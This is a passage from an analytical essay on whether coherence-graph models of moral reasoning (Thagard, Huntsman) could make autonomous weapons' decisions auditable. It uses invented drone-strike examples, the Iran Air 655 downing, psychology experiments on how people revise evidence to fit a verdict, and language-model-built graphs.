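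Huntsman shows how a single observation can determine which group of propositions to accept. He analysed six propositions about ending the war in Ukraine, taken from a February 2025 meeting between the American and Ukrainian presidents. Of the 32 ways to divide them into two groups, the best scored 1.5 and separated the case for pursuing diplomacy and an early ceasefire from the case that Russia breaks its agreements. The score did not determine which group to accept. Huntsman then treated as an observation the proposition that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and has consistently broken agreements. This meant accepting the rest of its group, including the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless.

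Anyone who disputes the word "consistently" will also dispute the outcome, so whoever decides what counts as an observation has considerable influence. An observation also helps answer a question only if a chain of links connects the two. Huntsman's full graph had separate parts, so accepting a fact about Russia could not settle anything in the part about Ukraine's gratitude to the United States.

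### Reversing the decision

Suppose the convoy is carrying missiles that it will soon fire at a city, and the drone has a small bomb that is unlikely to harm the hospital. People might then raise the weight of E–S to +0.9 and weaken H–S to −0.2. These weights are invented too.

Holding fire now scores −(0.9 − 0.2 − 1) = 0.3. Striking cuts neither of the links that changed, so it still scores 0.4, and the drone strikes because that score is higher.

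If the program must accept E and H and choose one action, it chooses to strike when the weight of E–S is greater than the strength of H–S plus the weight of H–W. In the original case, the weight of E–S was 0.5 and the sum was 1.4. After the changes, they are 0.9 and 0.8. Either change alone would have left the drone holding fire, since 0.9 is less than 1.4 and 0.5 is less than 0.8.

The conflict between striking and holding fire does not appear in this comparison, but its weight can still change the result. If that weight were −0.5 instead of −1, then with the new weights striking would score −0.1, holding fire −0.2, and accepting both 0. The program would therefore choose both actions, which a drone cannot carry out together. The designers can prevent this by giving the conflict enough weight or by requiring the program to accept exactly one action.

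### Finding the best division

Checking four options by hand is easy, but each extra undecided proposition doubles the number of options, so checking them all soon takes too long.

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general coherence problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for the maximum-cut problem and thousands of others. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But this result concerns how solving time grows with the size of the graph, and Huntsman points out that computers can find the exact answer for graphs of a useful size.

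For larger graphs, Thagard and Verbeurgt compare several shortcuts. The simplest goes through the propositions in some order and accepts or rejects each one, depending on which adds more satisfied weight at that point. Its answer can depend on the order, even when the facts and weights are the same. In the convoy case with the second set of weights, suppose the program has already accepted E and H. If it evaluates striking next, accepting the strike adds 0.9 and rejecting it adds 0.2, so the program accepts the strike, then rejects holding fire, and the drone attacks. If it evaluates holding fire first, accepting that adds 0.6 and rejecting it adds nothing, so the program accepts it. Rejecting the strike then adds 1.2, compared with 0.9 for accepting it, so the program rejects the strike and the drone holds fire.

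Thagard's programs instead use a neural network with one unit for each proposition, each with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive links make connected units raise each other's activation, and negative links make them lower it. The program repeatedly updates all the units at once until their activations stop changing, then accepts the propositions whose activation is above a threshold such as 0. With the original convoy weights, E and H fixed at 1 and both actions starting at 0.01, the first input is 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.01 = −0.31 to the strike unit and 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59 to the hold-fire unit. The strike unit's activation therefore falls while the hold-fire unit's rises, and each change reinforces the other.

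People can decide what each unit in this kind of neural network stands for and set the weights by hand, so the network does not have to learn from examples. Thagard and Verbeurgt cannot guarantee that the network will settle or find the best division, but they report good results in practice. ECHO handled cases with more than 150 propositions and settled in fewer than 200 rounds of updating.

A method called semidefinite programming guarantees a division that satisfies constraints with at least 87.8 percent of the greatest possible total weight. But Blokpoel and van Rooij warn that a division can score close to the maximum and still differ completely from the best one. In the convoy case, with the second set of weights, striking satisfies constraints with a total weight of 1.9 by Thagard and Verbeurgt's measure, and holding fire satisfies constraints with a total weight of 1.8. Holding fire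 therefore achieves about 95 percent of the maximum, so a method that returned it would meet the guarantee while giving the opposite answer to the best one. With slightly different weights, the method could return a strike when holding fire was best. For a weapon, it therefore seems safer to keep the graph small enough for an exact search.

### Several principles in one network

The convoy graph contains no principles as separate propositions. It represents the duty to protect hospitals only as a weight of −0.8 on a link. A network that includes principles as propositions can accept or reject them, as Rawls's method requires.

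Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker (2017), in *Computational models of ethical decision-making*, brought this approach into machine ethics. They reviewed existing methods and proposed a model that uses Thagard's several kinds of coherence to carry out a form of reflective equilibrium. The model assesses several ethical principles together and handles conflicts between them according to the situation. Jonker and colleagues report that Yilmaz's group intended it to serve as an artificial adviser on ethical questions and to help design models that make decisions. Huntsman and Thomas add that the approach can produce explanations of its reasoning.

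The army truck parked against a block of flats, from the earlier discussion of proportionality, can illustrate how principles behave in such a network. In this invented version, the program has to decide whether to fire now. It considers two principles, "protect our own troops" and "spare civilians". Each principle also has support from an earlier verdict that the program must accept:

| Link | Weight |
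|---|---|
| "Protect our own troops" and "fire now" | +0.6 |
| "Spare civilians" and "fire now" | −0.7 |
| "Protect our own troops" and "we were right to shell the mortar team" | +0.5 |
| "Spare civilians" and "we were wrong to shell the market" | +0.4 |

Four of the eight possible combinations score zero or more:

| Action | Principles accepted | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Both | 0 |
| Fire | Only "protect our own troops" | 0.3 |
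| Hold fire | Both | 0.1 |
| Hold fire | Only "spare civilians" | 0.2 |

The program selects firing because it can reject the principle that civilians should be spared. Rejecting that principle resolves a conflict weighted at 0.7 and loses only 0.4 of support from the verdict about the market.

Reflective equilibrium allows this, since people do give up principles that clash with too many of their other beliefs. But no army should let a weapon give up the duty to spare civilians because of one truck. People can also think that a duty is outweighed in a particular case and still regard it as a duty, while the program can only accept or reject it.

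The designers could require the program to accept both principles, just as it must accept certain observations. Only the combinations that keep both would remain, and holding fire would win by 0.1 to 0. The weights are unchanged, so the different verdict comes entirely from the designers' choice of which propositions the program may reject. The case for making the law of armed conflict compulsory is strong, and much stronger than the case for a commander's preferences about how to carry out the mission.

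Unlike a fixed ranking, the network can also change its answer in response to new facts. If "spare civilians" always ranked above "protect our own troops", the program would give the same answer whether the truck was carrying blankets or about to fire rockets at a crowded camp. In a network, "the truck is about to fire rockets at the camp" could add enough support for firing to change the result. This flexibility is the model's main attraction, but it also means that nobody can tell in advance which principle will prevail.

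### Conflicting norms and agreement between groups

Military systems often get their norms from more than one source. A drone might have an obligation to keep a convoy in view, a prohibition on crossing a border, and an obligation to return before its fuel runs low. If the convoy crosses the border and keeps going, the drone can keep following it only by breaking the other two norms.

Criado, Black and Luck (2016) applied coherence to such inconsistencies between norms, according to Huntsman and Thomas. The border example suggests why that might help. A coherence program can compare whole sets of norms instead of relying on exceptions that people wrote in advance. It might give up the obligation to follow the convoy so that it can keep the other two norms. If the convoy stops before the border, accepting that fact removes one of the conflicts, and the program may be able to keep all three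 norms until the fuel runs low.

Joseph and Prakken (2009) instead used coherence to help a group reach agreement. Suppose two allied armies want to share a drone. One forbids attacks within 500 metres of a hospital, while the other requires attacks on any convoy using a certain road. Part of the road passes 400 metres from a hospital, so the norms conflict there, although this is not obvious from their wording. If both armies accept the map, they can see the conflict and look for a version of the norms that fits with what each side already accepts. They might agree to attack convoys only further along the road.

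Huntsman and Thomas write that people had almost always built coherence graphs by hand, with the exception of Joseph and Prakken's method, which bases the links on what an underlying logic can deduce. In the example, a program could deduce from the two norms and the map that an attack on the stretch near the hospital would break the first army's rule, and add a negative link. An auditor could check that deduction step by step. It would be much harder to deduce how strongly the rule should count against letting the convoy through, and the two armies might disagree about that even if they agreed on every link.

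## Does a coherence graph show an auditor why the machine decided?

Huntsman claims that reasoning with a coherence graph is explainable because anyone can see which propositions the program accepted and compare the best division with others that score nearly as well. He also calls it ethical because people can enter ethical guidelines as stipulated propositions.

He makes these claims about software that analyses legal and political arguments, and adds that people must ultimately decide for themselves. With an autonomous weapon, no person makes a decision between the calculation and the shot, so both claims have to hold without that safeguard.

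### What an auditor gains

The graph of the convoy near a hospital has four propositions and four weighted links, and an auditor can see every consideration by name. If no proposition mentions a school, then no school influenced the decision. The auditor can also see that the hospital counted against the strike with a weight of 0.8, and can ask who chose that number.

An auditor can also see from the scores how close the decision was. With the first set of invented weights, holding fire scored 1.3 and striking scored 0.4, a margin of 0.9. To reverse a decision, the changes to the weights must add up to at least the margin. In this case, changing a single weight would be enough only if it turned support into conflict or conflict into support. With the second set, for a convoy about to fire missiles at a city, striking won by only 0.4 to 0.3. Changing the hospital's link with the strike from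 −0.2 to −0.31 would have stopped the attack. A log that listed only the two decisions would not show this difference in margin.

However, the division with the second-highest score may recommend the same action. In Huntsman's analysis of the meeting about Ukraine, the best division scored 1.5 and the next best in his table scored 0.5. They differ only in where they place the proposition about the need to engage both Russia and Ukraine. A weapon's log should therefore record the highest score for *each action*, so that the auditor can compare striking with holding fire.

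### Where the weights come from

Guarini argues that coherence cannot do as much in moral reasoning as Thagard hoped. Thagard had claimed that his theory avoids two old problems with building ethics on foundations: nobody has found foundations that most people accept, and the proposed ones are too thin to support much. Guarini considers this claim premature, partly because of the weights.

ECHO's record on historical scientific disputes is a fair test because scientists now largely agree on which theories should have won. Ethics has no comparable list of agreed answers. Guarini argues that even if it had one, many different sets of weights would fit all the agreed cases but give different answers for a new one.

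Suppose, for example, that two designers program the convoy graph. One gives the hospital's links weights of 0.8 and 0.6, as before, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.3. For an ordinary convoy, whose link to the strike has a weight of 0.5, both programs hold fire if the hospital is present and strike if it is not. Tests on these two cases would show no difference between the programs. But for the missile convoy, whose link has a weight of 0.9, the first program holds fire because the hospital's links total 1.4, while the second strikes because they total only 0.7.

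The same problem affects the balance between Thagard's four kinds of coherence. Guarini points out that the philosopher R. M. Hare would have given little or no weight to analogies between cases, because he distrusted the intuitions behind them. Thagard conceded that a strict follower of Kant might give no weight to empirical facts.

Bailey (2003) strengthens the objection in *Commentary on Guarini* by arguing that coherence cannot justify the weights, because people set them before the program calculates coherence. Setting the weights may itself be an ethical judgment. A designer who gives consequences a high weight has already taken a side in moral philosophy, and the program works out what follows from that choice.

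Rule-based systems contain arbitrary numbers too, such as the amount of civilian harm that a unit of military advantage can justify, and both kinds of system at least make their numbers visible. But a rule-based system may have only a few such numbers, so an auditor can question each one at length. An auditor could hardly do that for a coherence graph with 30 propositions, which form 435 pairs that could each need a weight.

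Another reply is to take the weights from data. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous system run many simulated scenarios with different levels of proportionality and protection for its own forces, derive weights for these attributes, and then decide whether to fire. A coherence model might get its weights in a similar way. The auditor could then trace each weight to a calculation, but simulations cannot establish how much a civilian's life *ought* to count, and whoever chooses the scenarios influences the weights.

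### One convoy or three trucks

Guarini's next objection concerns what counts as one proposition. Suppose a theory holds that an action is right only if it maximises happiness, and Jack broke a promise when doing so did not maximise happiness. It follows that Jack did wrong. Someone could derive two narrower principles from the theory, one about breaking promises and one about keeping them, and link each to the same conclusion. The network would then be more coherent, although nobody would have found a new reason to condemn Jack.

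Bailey thinks this is uncharitable. On his reading, Thagard compares different divisions of a single set of propositions and never claims that a larger set is better because it has more links. That answers the objection for Thagard's theory, but the problem remains for a weapon, because how someone splits the facts into propositions can change which division is most coherent.

Suppose the designer of the original convoy graph replaces "there is an enemy convoy" with three propositions, one for each truck, and gives each the old weight of 0.5. The total support for striking rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which is more than the hospital's 1.4. Striking now scores 0.4 and holding fire 0.3, so the drone attacks, although the trucks, the hospital and the bomb are the same as before. The designer could have avoided this by dividing the 0.5 among the trucks, and an auditor who looked for overlapping propositions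 would probably catch the mistake in a graph this small.

### Coherent pictures that are false

Propositions can fit together well without being true. A small illustration about the Netherlands in Huntsman and Thomas shows this, perhaps unintentionally. Its nine propositions include rival claims about which city is the capital and where parliament sits. Four divisions of the propositions tie for the highest score, and all four separate "Amsterdam is the capital" from "Parliament is in The Hague", because a capital and a parliament are usually in the same city and the Netherlands is an exception. Both propositions are true, so the program gets one of them wrong whichever group it accepts. A division that puts them in the same group is only near-optimal.

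Huntsman proposes "hard-coding" established facts, a form of data priority, to tie coherence to reality. The links cannot do this alone, because he instructs the language model that builds his graphs to ignore whether propositions are true and to give two false claims the full 10 out of 10 if they are consistent with each other. This is sensible, because a link should measure only fit, but it means that the truth has to come from the observations.

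*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers theoretical and experimental evidence that coherence in language models is associated with greater accuracy and truthfulness. But an enemy can deliberately make a false picture coherent. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to suggest that they would invade near Calais. Each deception supported the others, so a program that chose the most coherent interpretation of this evidence might have been especially easy to fool.

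Huntsman acknowledges that someone might hard-code a falsehood, but answers that lies cannot persist when people can easily unravel them. This may be reasonable for a public debate that lasts months, but a weapon could fire because of a falsehood before anyone unravels it.

### Opposite decisions with nearly equal scores

Sometimes more than one solution has the highest score. Huntsman analysed 20 propositions from the Melian Dialogue, in which the ancient historian Thucydides has Athens demand that the island of Melos submit. The program could group two of them, "Fairness and justice are crucial in conflict" and a claim about divine support for the just cause, with either the Athenian case for conquest or most of the Melian case against it, and the score was the same. If a weapon's graph had a tie like this, the weapon's moral principles could depend on which solution the software happened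 to find first.

A small change in wording can also produce a materially different graph. In *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (2025), rewording one proposition led to a graph with three equally good divisions. One kept all the propositions together, another set one apart, and the third set two apart.

Huntsman's reply is that comparing near-best solutions is part of the explanation. He also suggests combining them into probabilities with a Gibbs distribution, which gives each division a probability in proportion to

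`exp(coherence / T)`

where T is a number that people choose. For the missile convoy, the options are to strike (0.4), hold fire (0.3), accept both actions (0) or reject both (−1.3). If T is 0.1, striking gets a probability of 72 percent. If T is 1, it gets 36 percent, and if T is 0.01, it gets more than 99.9 percent. A commander who read "72 percent" might take it for the chance that the strike was right, but it depends heavily on T.

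A simpler safeguard would be to require a minimum margin before the drone attacks. If the minimum were 0.3, the drone would not attack the missile convoy with a margin of 0.1, and would hold fire or ask a person instead. Someone would have to choose this number too, but an auditor could easily find it and ask why it is not higher.

### A principle that the weapon accepts and breaks

Entering a guideline as a stipulated proposition does not ensure that the weapon will follow it. In the example of the army truck beside a block of flats, the designers could make the program accept both "protect our own troops" and "spare civilians". Holding fire won by 0.1 to 0 when the link between "protect our own troops" and "fire now" was 0.6. If the designers raise that link to 0.8, holding fire drops to −0.1 and the weapon fires. Its log would still list the principle "spare civilians" as accepted, along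 with "fire now".

The program has to accept the principle, but it represents the conflict between the principle and the shot only as a weight. Enough reasons for firing can outweigh it, however heavy it is. This may be acceptable for a general aim such as saving fuel, but a ban on attacking civilians should hold even when several smaller considerations add up against it.

Designers can solve this by forbidding the program to accept both "the blast would reach a hospital" and "strike now", however much support the strike has. Huntsman and Thomas describe a more general form of the coherence problem in which designers can enter an observation as a "hard" clause, which the program must satisfy. A similar clause could enforce the ban on accepting both statements.

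The model is now partly rule-based. The clause needs the same exceptions as any other coded rule about hospitals, and engineers could try to prove that the program never violates it. Tolmeijer and colleagues already class the coherence model from Yilmaz's group as a hybrid of principles set in advance and bottom-up elements. Mixing the two approaches is probably the most sensible way to use coherence in a weapon. The log would first list the options that a rule had excluded, then show how the program used the graph to choose among the rest. But it would be misleading to credit coherence with protecting hospitals, because that protection would come from the rule.

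### People who revised the evidence to fit their verdict

In a coherence model, a premise supports a conclusion, and the conclusion also supports the premise. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, philosophers disagree about whether principles and judgments should support each other in this way, and some worry that it is circular. Psychologists have tested how this two-way support affects people who have to reach a verdict.

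In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge a fictional libel case. An investor had posted a negative message about a software company on an internet bulletin board. The company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it had caused the bankruptcy, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

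In the first experiment, 54 students rated similar arguments before they knew anything about the case. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 to 5, on which positive numbers favour the company. Their main analysis left out six students who changed sides along the way:

| Verdict | Average rating before the case | Average rating after the verdict |
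|---|---|---|
| For the company (26 students) | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For the investor (22 students) | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The case was ambiguous enough to split the students almost evenly, yet 75 percent of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. At first, both groups had mildly favoured both the newspaper and the telephone comparisons. By the end, each group favoured the comparison that suited its verdict and rejected the other.

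People often justify a decision after they have made it, so Holyoak and Simon checked when the change happened. They told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and meanwhile asked which way they were leaning and collected their ratings. The ratings had already shifted by then and did not shift significantly further after the verdict. The students seem to have revised their view of the arguments as part of reaching a decision.

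A second experiment with 19 students found a similar shift when a week passed between the first ratings and the case. In the third experiment, which varied a single fact, half of the 64 students read that the investor had a history of honest criticism, and half that he had a history of harming companies. Of those who read that he had harmed companies, 78 percent decided for the company, compared with 28 percent of the others. This difference is unsurprising because a person's record is relevant to his motives, but the ratings on the other points also moved apart, from −0.27 and 0.01 before the case to 0.93 and −0.71 after it.

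In the original results, the groups ended up with clearly different views on whether the message was true, whether it had caused the collapse and whether the investor had broken a company rule. Their differences on free speech and the newspaper comparison were small enough to be due to chance. Simon (2004) later described this as a shift in all the other inferences, even those with little or no connection to the changed fact, which slightly overstates the results.

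Holyoak and Simon also reproduced the pattern in a program based on ECHO. They gave the program weak starting values for a set of opinions, with a slightly stronger value for doubt about regulating the internet. After processing the case, the program gave the verdict for the investor an activation of 0.92 out of 1 and strongly rejected every argument for the company. A tiny initial difference had produced an apparently one-sided case. Because the program updated its units partly at random, other runs of the same network gave the opposite verdict and reversed which arguments were accepted and rejected.

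The participants were students judging an invented lawsuit, so the numbers do not transfer to soldiers or weapons. The case also had no correct verdict, which means the experiments cannot show that the shifts made anyone's decision worse. But Huntsman and Thomas cite this research to support coherence as a model of human thinking. If the model is accurate in this respect, a weapon that uses it could show the same shifts.

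### A drone that discounts the children

Suppose a drone has an order to strike some trucks, and its camera reports children beside them. The program must accept the order, which supports the strike with a weight of 0.9. It gets a bonus of 0.3 for accepting the camera's report, but the report conflicts with the strike at a weight of −0.5. These are the scores:

| Strike | Children beside the trucks | Score |
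|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | 0.5 |
| Accept | Accept | 0.3 |
| Reject | Accept | −0.1 |
| Reject | Reject | −0.9 |

The drone strikes, and the program rejects the report that children are present. Without the order, the best option would be to hold fire and accept the report, with a score of 0.8. The order determines whether the program accepts that children are present, even though an order is not evidence about whether they are.

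A better solution is for the program to work in two steps, because requiring it to accept every camera report would protect false reports too. It first decides what is there, using a graph that contains no orders or actions, and then decides what to do. Holyoak and Simon themselves accept that some inferences should run mainly in one direction. For example, rain makes a lawn wet, but in southern California a wet lawn more likely means that someone has had the sprinklers on. The two-step design gives up some of the model's flexibility, but that seems a small sacrifice for keeping orders out of the evidence.

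Auditors can also test for the problem directly by removing the order, rerunning the program and checking whether any observation changes from rejected to accepted. The log should also store how certain the software was of each observation before it calculated coherence. This record would be more reliable than a person's memory. In the third experiment, about half an hour after giving their first ratings, the students remembered them as closer to their final views than they had been.

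### Applying the five audit tests

An officer can follow a small coherence graph, such as one with four propositions and their links. Larger graphs face the objection that Guarini considers most important, which is that people cannot work out the coherence of many beliefs in their heads, so they cannot use it to argue that one set of beliefs is better than another. Bailey replies that people might be justified in a moral belief without being able to tell that they are. That may be right for people, but an auditor must be able to check the justification. The auditor can use a computer to confirm that holding fire scored 1.3, but a commander would learn little from the score alone about why holding fire was right.

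The graph is faithful in that it contains everything that produced the decision, provided the program searches every division and the weapon acts on the best one. The list of accepted and rejected propositions is less faithful on its own. In the drone's log, "children beside the trucks: rejected" looks like a reason for the strike, but favouring the strike was part of why the program rejected the report. An auditor can see this only if the log also includes the weights and the original certainties.

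An exact search with a fixed way to break ties is repeatable, and so is a network with random updates if the log stores the random numbers. Investigators also need the finished graph, because software that builds a new one from the same facts may choose different weights.

A coherence graph's main strength is that it is *contestable*. An auditor can delete a proposition, change a weight or represent three trucks as one convoy, and see the new decision and its margin. But the auditor still has to think of the right change to try, and in a large graph the decision may depend on a combination of weights that nobody would think to vary together.

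The reasoning is *grounded* only if both the factual claims and the numbers attached to them have sources. The log can link "there is a hospital nearby" to a dated map, just as a rule-based system can. The −0.8 beside that claim also needs a source, but in most of these examples an auditor could trace it only to the person who entered it.

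## Can a coherence graph be built for a real military decision?

The destruction of Iran Air flight 655 is a more useful example than an invented convoy, because its facts can be checked and researchers have modelled the captain's decision as a coherence graph. Investigators compared what the crew told him with what the ship's computers recorded.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both civilian and military planes, and flew toward the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

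### What the captain heard and what the ship recorded

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his superiors' reviews of it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains in his review why Captain Will Rogers expected an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and US forces had received warnings of an unusual assault around the Fourth of July weekend. The rules of engagement let Rogers fire before anyone fired at him. When he learned of the aircraft, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

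Some of what he heard was true and some was false:

| Subject | What the captain heard or believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An F-14 fighter | An airliner |
| Transponder | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | The airliner was not sending that code |
| Altitude | Falling, in the last half minute | Rising, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Route | Unusually far from the centre of the air corridor | Inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide |
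| Radio warnings | No answer | No answer |

The transponder error probably began with an equipment setting. A ship can send a radio signal to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The operator had set the equipment to the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the equipment may have picked up the code of a different plane near Bandar Abbas. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Only one officer objected, suggesting that it might be commercial, so Fleischman's claim that nobody challenged the identification is not quite right.

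The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers gave the order to fire. Three other crew members supported the report, but it is unclear whether they did so independently. Crowe found that the ship's sensor data were accurate, so the mistake arose somewhere between the data and the spoken report.

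The false altitude report persisted after the engagement. Crowe initially told the public that the plane was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's inquiry established that it was climbing.

### Thagard's graph of the decision

Thagard modelled the captain's problem in his 1992 paper *Adversarial problem solving*. According to Huntsman and Thomas, he built a graph to assess whether "Track 4131", the ship's label for the aircraft, was a civilian plane or an F-14 preparing to attack. Some hypotheses describe an attack, such as "Track 4131 intended to attack", and others describe a commercial flight, such as "Track 4131 was a commercial airliner". The evidence comes almost word for word from the Fogarty report, and the graph also includes negations of some of it. The main part of the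 graph has 21 propositions and 36 links, out of 210 possible pairs. Thagard chose the links by hand and made each one positive or negative.

An auditor could see from the wording alone that one item of evidence combines an observation with a reason not to count it against the fighter hypothesis. According to the item, the crew reported no electronic emissions from the aircraft, but F-14s can fly without emissions. The auditor could split the item in two, rerun the program and see whether the second half had affected the result.

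But neither the wording nor the links would reveal that a report was false. A smaller graph, with invented weights, shows how much this can matter. It has two rival hypotheses, "attacking fighter" and "airliner", and six reports:

| Report | Hypothesis it supports | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to radio warnings | Fighter | 0.4 |
| Flying toward the ship | Fighter | 0.3 |
| Military transponder code | Fighter | 0.5 |
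| Descending | Fighter | 0.4 |
| Inside an air corridor | Airliner | 0.4 |
| Transponder code that airliners use | Airliner | 0.3 |

If the program must accept every report and exactly one hypothesis, it picks the hypothesis with more total support. Suppose that "climbing" would support the airliner by 0.4. An auditor who corrects the two false reports then gets these totals:

| Reports in the graph | Fighter | Airliner |
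|---|---|---|
| As the captain heard them | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Military code removed | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| "Descending" changed to "climbing" | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Both corrected | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Correcting either error alone does not change the graph's answer, but correcting both does. Crowe judged the errors one at a time and concluded that the transponder code error was not critical and that the altitude error probably was not. An auditor who tested the small graph the same way would also dismiss each error, and would miss that the two together had decided the outcome.

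Crowe could still have been right about the real decision. If the silence and the course had weights of 0.7 and 0.6, the fighter hypothesis would still score higher, 1.3 to 1.1, even with both reports corrected. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because the crew would otherwise have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had the same duty to defend his ship.

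That last argument depends on a rule about the burden of proof. In Crowe's view, Rogers could suspect the aircraft until someone proved it harmless, and "the proof never came". A graph that only compares explanations does not include this rule. "Airliner" can score slightly higher than the alternative without settling whether a captain may fire at something that is probably an airliner but might be about to attack 300 sailors. Whether he may fire is the more important judgment for an auditor of moral reasoning, and the graph would need separate propositions to represent it.

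Four crew members believed the aircraft was descending. If three of them were repeating the first, a graph with a separate proposition for each report would count one mistake four times, the same problem as with the three trucks in the earlier convoy. A log should therefore record which display or person each report came from.

### ChatGPT rates the same pairs

In the summer of 2024, Huntsman and Thomas had ChatGPT 4 rate Thagard's 36 linked pairs for consistency. They kept his choice of which propositions to link, gave the model background from the Fogarty report, asked for 10 ratings of each pair and took the median. These are the four pairs on which the median differed most from Thagard's rating:

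| First proposition | Second proposition | Explanation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Track 4131 was an F-14 | Track 4131 was taking off | ChatGPT rated them consistent; Thagard's graph has a negative link |
| Track 4131 intended to attack | Track 4131 was taking off | As above |
| Track 4131 intended to attack | Track 4131 was not responding to verbal warnings | ChatGPT mentioned technical failures and misunderstandings |
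| The crew reported no electronic emissions, but F-14s can fly without them | Track 4131 was a commercial airliner | ChatGPT mentioned airliners' navigation and communication signals |

Huntsman and Thomas themselves judged ChatGPT's rating better in all four cases and called its performance "superhuman". They did not ask independent judges to compare the ratings without knowing which came from the model, and Thagard was the only human in the comparison.

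The first two cases are weak evidence. A fighter can take off, and Huntsman later acknowledged that Thagard had recognised this but treated the pairs as inconsistent "for technical reasons". One possible reason is that two hypotheses can compete in Thagard's theory when each separately explains the same evidence. His negative link would then mean that the hypotheses are rivals, while ChatGPT's positive rating means that both can be true, so the link and the rating could both be correct.

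The third case is more convincing. People fail to answer a radio for many reasons, and the crew of flight 655 did not answer even though they did not intend to attack. If ChatGPT lowered the rating because silence can have other causes, it weakened a link that had supported the wrong conclusion.

In the fourth case, ChatGPT's reason suggests that it counted the absence of emissions as evidence against an airliner, since airliners use radios and navigation equipment. But both statements were true on the day. The Vincennes detected no emissions that identified the aircraft, and the aircraft was an airliner, so a lower rating does not seem to be an improvement.

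ChatGPT also had an advantage over the captain. Its background material came from an investigation report written after the event, and it had probably seen accounts of this famous disaster in training. Good ratings under these conditions do not show that a model could have rated the pairs well at 6:53 that morning, by the investigators' clock, when nobody on the ship knew the answer.

The comparison also covers only the links. Huntsman and Thomas do not report which hypotheses a program would accept with either set of ratings, so it is unclear whether the new ratings favour "airliner". They do point to data and scripts that Huntsman has put online, which makes their work easier to contest than most of the military records involved.

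### How a language model builds a graph

For the Vincennes, Thagard had already written the propositions and picked the pairs. Huntsman has since automated these steps too, in a process with four stages:

1. A language model extracts the most important propositions from a text.
2. A language model picks out the related pairs and rates the consistency of each from 0 to 10.
3. The researcher repeats stage 2 many times and takes the median rating of each pair.
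4. Ordinary software converts the ratings to weights between −1 and +1 and finds the division with the highest coherence.

The last stage does not use a language model. There are about a million ways to divide 21 propositions and about four million ways to divide 23, so a computer can check every one.

Huntsman's analysis of the 2025 meeting between the American and Ukrainian presidents shows what the earlier stages involve. The language model GPT-4o produced a list of claims from the transcript. Merging some claims and rewording others, including replacing pronouns with names, left 19. A second model, o3-mini, then built the graph five times.

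The individual ratings in Huntsman's slides on the method vary. Only three of the five graphs linked the claim that diplomacy requires engaging both sides with the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless, and their ratings for that link were 10, 5 and 6. In this early version, Huntsman kept the links that appeared in most of the graphs, averaged their ratings, and rounded the averages to a few fixed weights. An average of 7.8 became +0.5 and an average of 8 became +1, so an auditor who saw only the final graph would think that the pair averaging 8 fitted together twice as well as the pair averaging 7.8.

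Huntsman now uses medians from 25 to 50 runs. The median, or middle rating, minimizes the total distance to all the ratings and is less sensitive than the average to unusual ratings. For one pair in the Ukraine graph, the five ratings were 3, 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the average was 1.6 but the median was 0.

Researchers can check whether they have enough runs by taking medians of larger and larger samples and seeing whether the graph stops changing. *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* mostly uses 15 runs, but one of its graphs settled more slowly and needed 28. The paper argues that repeated runs are independent samples, so the only statistical concerns are how much the runs vary and how fast the graph settles.

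That argument covers random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. In the Ukraine example, one claim was that President Zelenskyy had not expressed *sufficient* gratitude to the United States, and another was that Ukraine had expressed gratitude *multiple times*. A person can say thank you several times and still, in someone's opinion, not say it enough. But o3-mini rated the pair 0, completely inconsistent, in all five runs. Fifty more runs would probably have repeated the mistake and made it look more certain.

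Taking medians can also remove a real conflict. In the earlier example of the drone and the crowded market, all three statements together conflict, but no two of them do. A model that has to assign the conflict to a pair might mark a different pair in each run. If three runs mark three different pairs, each pair is consistent in two of the three runs, so the median graph has no conflict even though every individual graph has one. Because the median may not match any of the individual graphs, the log should include them too.

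The cybersecurity paper also suggests checking samples of the reasoning the model wrote before it rated a link. This would be useful if a rating looked strange, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the written reasoning had produced the rating.

### Testing graph-building on 76 puzzles

To measure how well models build graphs, researchers need cases with a known correct answer. Huntsman and Thomas created them by working backward. They first generated a random graph and then used an algorithm to write propositions that fit it exactly. Their paper illustrates the method with five sentences:

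- a: The living room is hot.
- b: The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold.
- c: The kitchen is bright.
- d: The kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot.
- e: The living room is bright and the bedroom is cold.

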